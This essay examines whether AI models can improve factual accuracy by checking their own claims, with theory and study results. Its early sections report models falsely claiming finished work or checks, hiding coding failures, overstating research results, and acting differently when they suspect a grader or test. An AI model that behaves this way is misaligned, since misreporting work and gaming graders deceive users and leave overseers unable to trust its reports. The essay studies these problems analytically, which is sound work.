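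OpenAI tests for the same kind of falsehood, including false reports of finished actions and of verification, on coding tasks chosen to provoke it. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The improvement may not have lasted. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report from The New Stack that, in later tests by OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failures in its coding work at double the rate of another model. Owen notes that the report's headline does not name the other model. In September 2026, OpenAI also disclosed six incidents outside these tests in which its models had hidden mistakes or made up data, as reported in *“Not solved”* (Constantin, 2026) for The Next Web.

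Long research projects give models more chances to make unchecked claims. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. The models had run the experiments themselves, so they could have checked each claim against their own records.

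Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This is weaker evidence about checking, because a study can fail through poor judgement even if every statement in it is true.

Poor judgement also affects how models use sources. When Anthropic had teams work on biology problems with Mythos 5.2, it found the model highly capable of supporting literature reviews. But it also found that the model cited work "with only shallow contextual relevance" and overrated the novelty of small variations (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

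### Saving effort or looking finished

Models may skip checks because most requests are too easy to justify them. A model that opened five papers before every answer would be slow and expensive. Anthropic's guide fits this explanation. At high effort, Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting, and Anthropic suggests a lower effort level when this takes too long.

Saving tokens can't explain the false reports, though. Leaving out the sentence about the game would have used fewer tokens, and it takes only a few words to admit that a search tool is broken or to say where an answer came from. Yet 70.1% of the time that a coding task's files contained a finished solution, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user. GPT-5.6 Sol also did far worse than GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, where saving tokens should matter least.

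The other explanation is that training has rewarded answers that look complete. If the grader of a training task sees only the final message, a false report of a successful test may score higher than an admission that no test was run. Scoring that rewards guessing would have a similar effect on factual questions. OpenAI's results offer some support for this explanation. The company changed Astra's training, including the grading, and the new model misrepresented its work much less. Astra is also more capable, so the grading may not explain all of the improvement.

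There are also signs that models take graders into account. Using its translation tool, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 acted as if a hidden grader were checking its work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges from experience that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly. A simpler possibility is that models are imitating their training text, which contains many notes in which programmers write "in my runs."

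Saving effort therefore probably accounts for much of the checking that models silently skip on easy requests, while training better explains claims of checks that never happened. Raising the effort setting or asking for a check should help the officer with the omissions, but a model that has learned to make its work look finished may respond to the same request by reporting a check it didn't make.

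### Scores from tests the developer chose

Some published scores are better than what users get. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives each model's highest score across all effort levels, so the same model may do worse at its default setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

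Other scores may be worse than what users get, because OpenAI ran its tests of coding deception and broken search without the standard instructions its products include to prevent such behaviour. Mistakes can also make scores wrong, and OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health test nineteen days after publishing the Astra card because it had misconfigured the earlier run.

A model may also change its behaviour when it recognises a test. Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, the audit understates how often they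 make false claims to real users.

Outside testing only partly solves the problem. The evaluation group METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and wrote a summary for the system card. Anthropic could review and edit that summary before METR approved the final text.

The developers' documents are good evidence that settings, instructions and training change how careful a model is, but they don't show how much the officer's page would improve if the model checked it. OpenAI already has the flagged conversations and a way to grade the answers, so it could measure this by rerunning the conversations with an instruction to check.

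## Why checking could beat answering: the theoretical case

An unaided check can improve the officer's page only if the model can tell its correct claims from its wrong ones. There are several theoretical reasons to expect that it often can, though most are stronger for puzzles and mathematics than for facts.

### Errors in judging and errors in writing

Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with the simpler task of sorting them into valid and invalid. Among all statements of the form "this person was born on that date", let $V$ be the valid ones and $E$ the errors. A *base model*, which has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, gives each statement $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$. Its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to statements in $E$.

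The same probabilities can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. The test for this classifier is an even mixture of valid statements from the training distribution and errors picked at random. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

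The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the probability of the accepted statements under the model and their probability under the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if it were large, rescaling the model's probabilities for those statements would fit the training text better.

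Suppose the training text doesn't include a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the true one, and gets half of the test wrong. With $\delta = 0$, the bound gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$. The model's actual error rate is 364/365.

The theorem means that a base model that cannot separate valid statements from errors will also write errors. It doesn't guarantee that a model that writes errors can spot them, so the factor of two doesn't prove that models judge better than they write. In the birthday example, the classifier does no better than chance. The theorem's classifier is also tested on random errors, while a real check has to catch errors that the model itself was likely to write, which are probably harder to spot.

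For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. References fit this pattern less well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most references appear many times, because authors publicise their work, yet models are notorious for inventing them. The paper suggests that a neural network may store titles less well than a database. If so, a model has more information for checking an invented reference than an unseen birthday, since the right paper may have appeared many times in its training text.

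The bound doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated. Further training could move a model in that direction, so there must be another reason chatbots still guess.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame test scoring for models' guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining.

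A model that is 30% sure of an answer expects 0.3 points from guessing on such a test and nothing from abstaining. If each wrong answer costs $L$ points, the guess is worth

$$0.3 - 0.7L,$$

which is −0.4 for a penalty of 1, −1.8 for a penalty of 3 and −6.0 for a penalty of 9. The model should then abstain whenever a mistake costs more than about 0.43 points. In general a guess pays only if the model's confidence exceeds $L/(1+L)$, so a penalty of 3 calls for 75% confidence.

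On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now answered almost every question, getting 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. About nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini had therefore mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, so it could identify such questions fairly well.

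If training has led a model to state a guess with 30% confidence as flatly as a fact, asking it afterwards how sure it is may reveal the doubt. But the argument only shows which behavior scores best under a given rule, not how much such scoring has shaped any particular model. Developers now also publish scores that subtract points for wrong answers, such as the net score on AA-Omniscience.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam that doesn't penalize errors and hold back elsewhere. They concede that users rarely specify a penalty.

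### Filtering a model's own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap by what judgement is worth in practice. Let $J(f)$ be the average true score of a model $f$ on some task. A verifier $g$ rates each of the model's answers, and a rule $w$ turns the rating into a weight, for example 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Writing $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ for the model's answers after this reweighting, the gap is

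$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, this is the improvement the model gets from filtering its own answers. This measure is narrower than the general definition of the gap, because good judgement increases it only when there are better answers to select. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the most the model could still gain, since a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point.

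For a single question, the gap works out as

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where $u$ is the true score of an answer. Filtering therefore helps exactly when the weights correlate positively with the truth among the answers that the model actually gives. Suppose the model dates the town's speed limit correctly, to 2011, in 30% of attempts, and its check accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those accepted is

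$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 46\%,$$

a gap of 16 percentage points. If the check accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero. It would also be zero if the model never came up with 2011, however reliably it would have recognised that year.

The usual reason to expect a positive gap comes from computer science. Solving a sudoku takes search, while checking a filled grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that any reliable checker can be turned into a solver by proposing grids until one passes, so the extra work in solving is the search. With an approximate checker, the same procedure raises the average quality of the answers but doesn't guarantee a right one.

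Unlike a finished sudoku, a factual answer doesn't contain the evidence that it is right. Nothing about the number 2011, for example, shows that it is the right year. For this reason, Song and colleagues expected no gap on trivia, and they found gaps of less than one percentage point. *The Future of Facts* (2026) revisits this result. Even when a task is easy to check in principle, a given model may not be able to check it well. On small sudokus, filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 9% to about 26%, but it did not improve the accuracy of smaller Qwen-2 models.

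### Sharpening

Selecting among answers cannot put new facts into a model, so any improvement has to come from something it already contains. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the process *sharpening*. They start from a *self-reward*, a score $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$ for how certain the model is of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, computed without outside feedback. Sharpening is any procedure that shifts the model towards

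$$\arg\max_y\, r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x),$$

the answer it is most certain of. This could mean sampling many answers and keeping the best, or training the model on the winners so that it later gives them at once.

The simplest self-reward is the probability of the whole answer. This can favour a different answer from the one the model writes piece by piece. Suppose a reference must start with Smith (60% probability) or Jones (40%). Ten titles are equally likely after Smith, but after Jones a single title has a probability of 90%. A program that always picks the most likely next piece writes Smith and one of the ten titles, a reference with a probability of only 6%. Comparing whole references would instead select Jones with the 90% title, which has a probability of 36%.

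Finding the most likely whole answer can be very hard in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Judging an answer therefore has an advantage over writing one here, even though both use the same weights. Writing piece by piece is guaranteed to find the most likely answer only if that answer has a probability above one half.

How much work sharpening takes depends on *coverage*. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as the average of $1/\pi(y^* \mid x)$ over prompts, where $\pi(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability of the best answer $y^*$ under the original model. The Jones reference would turn up about once in three attempts, while an answer with a probability of one in a thousand would take about a thousand. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that relies on sampling and scoring answers can avoid this kind of increase.

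Sharpening also works only if the answers a model is most certain of tend to be true. In the sharpening experiments, mostly on reasoning, picking the likeliest of 50 answers often beat the piece-by-piece answer. But if the training text repeats a popular misconception, the model may be most certain of that misconception, and sharpening would make it repeat the error more consistently.

### The arithmetic of a check

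The officer doesn't want a filter that picks one answer from 50. The page already exists, and the check goes through its claims. Whether this leaves the page better or worse depends on five numbers:

- $e$, the share of claims that are wrong at the start
- $d$, the share of wrong claims that the check flags
- $s$, the share of flagged wrong claims that the model then repairs
- $f$, the share of right claims that the check flags by mistake
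- $k$, the share of flagged right claims that are still right afterwards

The check repairs a fraction $ds$ of the wrong claims, so $e(1-ds)$ remain. It also spoils a fraction $f(1-k)$ of the right ones. The final error rate is the sum,

$$e' = e(1-ds) + (1-e)f(1-k),$$

and the check helps only if it repairs more than it spoils:

$$e\,ds > (1-e)\,f(1-k).$$

The next table applies this to 1,000 claims, of which 200 are wrong. Its last column gives the starting error rate at which each check would break even.

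| Check | $d$ | $s$ | $f$ | $k$ | Repaired | Spoiled | Final error rate | Break-even $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 60 | 24 | 16.4% | 9.1% |
| Good | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 152 | 1 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Poor | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 12 | 48 | 23.6% | 50% |

The poor check is more likely to flag a wrong claim than a right one, but it still makes the page worse. This is because the page has four times as many right claims to spoil as wrong ones to fix, and the model repairs only 30% of the errors it finds. Finding an error and fixing it are separate abilities, and *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes measuring them separately.

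The more accurate a model is, the better a check must be to avoid doing harm. Using the same accounting, Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that the repair rate, $ds$, must be at least three times the spoiling rate, $f(1-k)$, for a model that is right 75% of the time, and at least 19 times for one that is right 95% of the time. The middling check would therefore lower the accuracy of any model with an error rate below 9.1%. Stronger models' errors may also be harder to find. When Song and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and made the answering model stronger, the gap shrank.

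A before-and-after score doesn't show how many answers a review repaired and how many it spoiled. Reitich reanalyses a published test in which GPT-4's score on 200 arithmetic word problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the review spoiled at least eight right answers if it repaired no errors, and as many as 17 if it repaired all nine. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that review spoiled at most 2.1% of all items on a benchmark with easily verified solutions, but up to 13.25% on others.

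Asking for a second and third check doesn't remove the problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if the rates stay constant, accuracy converges to a limit that doesn't depend on where it started. In the notation used here, the error rate approaches

$$\frac{f(1-k)}{ds + f(1-k)},$$

which is also the break-even rate in the table. Repeating the middling check takes the error rate from 20% to 16.4%, 14.0% and 12.4%, but never below 9.1%. Repeating the poor one drives it up towards 50%.

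Yang and colleagues tested eight models and eight datasets and found that such curves closely matched the results of five rounds of self-correction. Most of the models were small, and each round just asked the question again. On a real page the rates probably wouldn't stay constant, because the errors left after one check are disproportionately the kind that check misses.

### Deleting instead of repairing

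The officer could instead ask the model to delete whatever it flags. Then $s$ and $k$ no longer matter, and the error rate among the remaining claims is

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)(1-f)}.$$

This is lower than $e$ whenever $d > f$, which is a much easier condition to meet. The error rate is now 10.0% with the middling check, 1.3% with the good one and 19.0% with the poor one, so even the poor check lowers it slightly.

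Deleting the claims that fail a check shortens the page and removes some correct claims along with the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 claims, the poor check deletes 40 wrong ones and 120 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong claim does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. The middling check deletes 120 wrong claims and 80 right ones. When a reference is fabricated, the sentence that relied on it must be deleted too, or the officer is left with an unsupported claim.

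Kalai and colleagues tested this kind of check on four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it said "I don't know". GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. In the terms used above, $d$ was roughly 0.68 and $f$ roughly 0.14. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also made fewer errors and lost some accuracy, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy alone would reject the check for all four.

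With guessing allowed, Kalai and colleagues had the models pick the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, which raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points. This is a limited test of repair, because picking can help only when exactly one of the two answers is right. Still, the same models on the same questions were much better at dropping doubtful answers than at replacing them with right ones.

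### Whether an unaided check adds anything

The main objection to unaided checking is that it adds no information, because the same weights do the writing and the checking. *Odds Law* (2026) states formally that a verdict cannot carry more information about whether a claim is correct than the evidence the checker can see. By the same argument, further checks help only if each brings new, independent evidence, so three reviews of the same evidence are worth little more than one.

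Huang and colleagues accept the premise and reply that the gain comes from computation. The model's text reflects only a little of what the weights contain, because the model wrote it piece by piece and never compared whole alternatives. A check uses more computation on one claim and gives the model a different question. The model was continuing a paragraph about pedestrian injuries when it wrote the claim, but now it has to say when this town brought in its limit. The new wording may bring out information that the paragraph did not.

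Some evidence suggests that asking the same model to check its answers in different ways yields partly separate information. Song and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 judge its answers in three ways: labelling them correct or incorrect, reasoning to a yes-or-no verdict, and reasoning to a score. The best single method gave a gap of 2.5 percentage points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7 points.

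Each side is right about a different kind of error. If the weights contain the year 2011 and the draft missed it, an unaided check can recover it. If the weights don't contain the year, the check can at best detect that the model has no good grounds for any year, so $d$ is high but $s$ is near zero. The best result is then to delete the date or mark it as uncertain. A misconception firmly encoded in the weights is worse, because the check is likely to pass it.

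Consulting a source removes the limit on information, but it may not improve the answers. Reitich took 500 arithmetic problems and showed a small model, Llama 3.2, solutions written by another model, Mistral. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. A bad source could likewise add more errors to the officer's page than it removes.

This theory doesn't give values for $d$, $s$, $f$ and $k$. They depend on the model, the instruction and the kind of claim, and measuring them requires a record of each claim before and after the check. Experiments also have to establish how many of a model's factual errors concern things it has stored.

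## Facts that models store but do not produce

Researchers have to measure a model's knowledge separately from its answers to find out how often it answers wrongly despite storing the fact. Calderon and colleagues did this for 13 models with WikiProfile, a test of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

### Ten questions about each fact

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group. Two of the ten questions about it are encoding tests, in which the model is given the start of the article and must supply Paterson's name. Four are recall questions, which ask for either the bassist or the band, each in two wordings, without showing the article. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions. Each model answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, and another model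 graded the more than four million answers.

Calderon and colleagues sort each fact into one of five profiles for each model:

- *Encoding failure*: the model fails both the encoding tests and the recall questions.
- *Recall failure*: the model has encoded the fact but fails the recall questions even with thinking.
- *Direct recall*: the model has encoded the fact and passes the recall questions without thinking.
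- *Recall with thinking*: the model has encoded the fact but passes only with thinking.
- *Inference without encoding*: the model fails the encoding tests but passes the recall questions with thinking, perhaps by working out the answer from other facts.

The table gives the share of facts in each profile for six of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
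|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. Thinking recovered more than half of these for both models, and between 40% and 65% for all the models trained to think. It recovered at most 20% of the facts that these models had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored.

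A larger model can have more recall failures than a smaller one, because it stores more facts that it could fail to recall. From the 1-billion-parameter to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Newer models aren't always better. GPT-5.2 encoded and recalled fewer facts than GPT-5.

Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers very probably train on it. A model is much less likely to have stored the date of a small town's speed limit, so the 95–98% figure does not apply to the officer's page.

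### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Encoding requires a pass on only one of two tasks, while recall requires a pass on all four questions, which widens the gap by definition. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing any question about any fact, independently of the others. It would then encode

$$1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%$$

of the facts but recall only

$$0.8^4 \approx 41\%,$$

even though every question is equally hard. Real results are less extreme, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others.

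On the questions that ask for the bassist, GPT-5 without thinking answered both wordings correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. It failed on the other 17%, compared with 35% when it also had to name the band, so about half of the apparent recall problem comes from also asking the question in reverse. The wording made no significant difference in any of the 104 comparisons that Calderon and colleagues ran.

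The reverse questions raise a further doubt, because both encoding tasks lead from the band to the bassist. A model that never learned to get from Paterson to the band would still count as having stored the fact and failed to recall it. On the multiple-choice questions, however, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse versions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions.

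The reverse multiple-choice question lists four bands, so another possible explanation is that the model recalls each band's bassist, which is the direction it learned, and picks the band that matches Paterson. Under either explanation, the models can recognise answers that they can't produce, and an unaided check relies on this ability.

Models have more trouble recalling obscure facts than storing them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Thinking raised recall by 20 percentage points for obscure facts and 11 for popular ones. A model that gets an obscure fact wrong may therefore still have it stored.

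### Why thinking helps with simple facts

It's surprising that thinking helps here, since naming a bassist takes no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this with three models whose thinking can be switched off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions that asked for facts such as a book's author or a vehicle's manufacturer. For each question they collected 100 answers with thinking and 100 without.

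They then measured how often at least one of $k$ answers was right. Thinking raised this share for all three models, nearly doubling it in some cases, and the advantage often grew with $k$. Thinking therefore brings out answers that the model would almost never give without it, as well as making likely answers likelier. It helped no more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones.

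One possible reason thinking helps is that it gives the model more computation. The network runs once for every token it writes, so a longer text adds computation before the answer, regardless of the text's content. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With its own thinking, the model averaged 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler accounted for most of the gain on single answers.

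Part of this effect could come from the thinking mode itself, if training has made the model better in that mode. The researchers tested this by supplying the phrase only once in the same mode. The model did worse than it did with the repeated phrase, so the length of the filler matters. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens, then made them worse. When the model had many attempts, no amount of filler matched real thinking.

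The content of the model's thinking also affects its answers. Gekhman and colleagues listed the facts mentioned in the thinking and removed those that restated the question or gave away the answer. With thinking switched off, the same model did clearly better when given this list than when given filler of similar length. For example, it named the wrong tenth king of Nepal both with and without filler, but named the right one after reading a list of the first nine. Some lists could still have contained the answer's name, because the filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question. This would exaggerate the effect.

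Asking a model to think may work less well if its developer hasn't trained it to. In WikiProfile, the models trained to think gave right answers more consistently when they did. When Calderon and colleagues prompted the three larger Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, these models became more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less likely to get nearly all of them right.

### When a recalled fact is false

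The facts a model recalls while working out an answer may be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the thinking behind 100 answers to each question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its success rate with only true ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, and the researchers interpret a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts make correct answers less likely.

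This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the success rates come from as few as ten answers, and random error in the rate on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect. The researchers also didn't insert false facts to see whether the answers changed. A false intermediate fact is a good warning that the answer may be wrong, but the study doesn't show how often it causes the error.

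Keeping only the answers whose intermediate facts were all true would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But this requires a web search for every intermediate fact, and looking up the answer itself would usually be simpler.

### Answers that almost never come out

Models fail to produce some facts they store, even after many attempts. *Inside-Out* tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. The researchers collected 1,000 answers to each question and added the right one if it was missing. They then compared ways of ranking the answers, measuring each by how often it placed a right answer above a wrong one.

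Two of the rankings used measures observable from outside the model, the probability that the model would write the answer and the probability that it would call the answer correct when asked. A third used a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity as it processes a question and an answer. The probe did best for every model and every type of question. On average, it ranked 40% more pairs correctly than the best outside measure, but the gain varied from 57% for Gemma 2 to only 14% for Llama 3.

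In one case, Gemma 2 was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It gave a probability of 76% to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The model never wrote the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. For 9% of all the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

The information in these answers must have come from the model, not from the probe's training, because the researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions and removed those that overlapped with the test. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, since the questions about marriages, for example, had more than 200 different candidate answers each on average.

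But a probe shows only that a trained classifier can extract the information, not that the model uses it or could be made to state it. The probe also has an advantage over the model because it learns from labelled examples. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 1,600 requests to recognise what each one called for, such as a search or a calculation. The probes were right on 92% to 95% of new requests, much better than the same models did when classifying them in words. But the models had seen only four examples, so some of the difference may come from the probes' training rather than hidden knowledge.

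One result in *Inside-Out* matters more to the officer, who can't look inside a chatbot. For every model and every type of question, asking the model whether each answer was correct ranked the answers better than the model's probability of writing them did. The models could therefore judge some answers that they were unlikely to write.

Being able to recognise the right answer helps little if the model never generates it. Taking the model's most likely token at each step gave an average accuracy of 21.2%. Having the probe pick the best of the model's 1,000 answers raised accuracy only to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the list raised it to 32.0%, but nobody does that in ordinary use.

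### How recognition outlasts recall

Real training data is too large for anyone to count how often a fact appears in it. For *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre therefore invented 150 facts, such as a drug named Hoibalbali that cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. After each pass through the data, they tested the models on answering questions about the facts and judging statements about them.

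All eight models learned to judge the statements before they could answer the questions. More training usually closed the gap, but it never closed for Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, the models soon lost the ability to answer the questions. Their ability to judge the statements declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

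Some of this lead may come from familiarity alone. In the paper's examples, the false statements pair Hoibalbali with a real disease such as malaria. A model could reject such a statement because it had never seen the two names together, even if it hadn't learned what Hoibalbali cures. Telling two invented drugs apart would be a harder test.

These experiments may explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia. A model recognises a fact before it can produce it, but with enough exposure it can do both, and models may have seen popular trivia often enough for that. Song and colleagues also used a different method, having models judge their own answers rather than false statements made up by a researcher.

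Davidson and his co-authors also changed the answers to some facts and continued the training. The models then gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. None of the training sentences stated that the old answer was wrong, and real updates often omit this too. For example, an article about a town's new 30 km/h limit rarely mentions that pages with the old limit are now out of date.

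GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash have a milder form of the same problem. When asked about the US singles chart, they were better at rejecting other songs from the top ten than songs that had held the stated position a week earlier or later. An unaided check is therefore likely to miss claims that used to be true.

### A disputed basketball score

The study tested commercial models on real facts by asking for stock market closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gives the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepts 80% of true scores and rejects 88% of false ones.

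The paper calculates that if GPT 5.4 judges both scores, it will side with Alice in 70% of disputes and with Bob in 2.4%. It will accept both scores in 10% and neither in 17.6%. These figures come from multiplying the rates:

$$0.80 \times 0.88 = 70.4\%, \qquad 0.20 \times 0.12 = 2.4\%.$$

That is valid only if the two judgements are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to reject Bob's score when it accepts Alice's. They probably aren't, because a model that remembers the game should judge both scores correctly.

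Suppose the model always judges both scores correctly for the half of the games whose scores it can give. To match the overall rates, it must then accept 60% of true scores and reject 76% of false ones in the other half. If its judgements are independent within that half, Alice wins

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.60 \times 0.76 \approx 73\%$$

of disputes, and Bob wins

$$0.5 \times 0.40 \times 0.24 = 4.8\%,$$

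twice the published figure. With no assumption about independence, the same rates allow anything from 68% to 80% for Alice and from 0% to 12% for Bob.

It would also be misleading to compare Alice's 70% with the 50% that the model gets right when asked for the score. In the dispute, Alice has already supplied the right answer, so even tossing a coin would pick it half the time. A fairer comparison uses a coin to settle every dispute in which the model accepts both scores or neither. Alice then wins

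$$\frac{0.80 + 0.88}{2} = 84\%$$

of the time, whether or not the judgements are independent. If the model could use only the scores it can produce, it would settle half of the disputes correctly and toss a coin for the rest, so Alice would win 75%. Recognition therefore adds about nine percentage points, although each of the underlying rates has a margin of error of five to seven points.

Checking a draft is probably harder than settling this dispute, because the errors in a draft are the model's own, while the false scores in the test were true scores randomly changed by up to ten points. Checking with a different model helps less than it might seem, because models share errors. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false market value 3.3 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

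The models also never declined to judge a statement, although GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT model in the test, often refused to give lottery numbers and occasionally refused to give basketball scores. A user who asks "is this right?" may therefore get a confident reply from a model that would have refused to supply the fact.

### Whether more thinking brings out more facts

The two studies of thinking found that it recovers many facts, but *The Future of Facts* reports that more reasoning effort hardly changes how many answers are right. The table shows that paper's results at low and medium effort, averaged over the market, basketball and lottery questions.

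| Model | Right answers, low → medium | True statements accepted | False statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% → 45% | 82% → 90% | 64% → 61% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% → 31% | 71% → 91% | 54% → 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% → 64% | 82% → 86% | 83% → 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% → 62% | 89% → 90% | 75% → 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35% → 35% | 78% → 63% | 56% → 63% |

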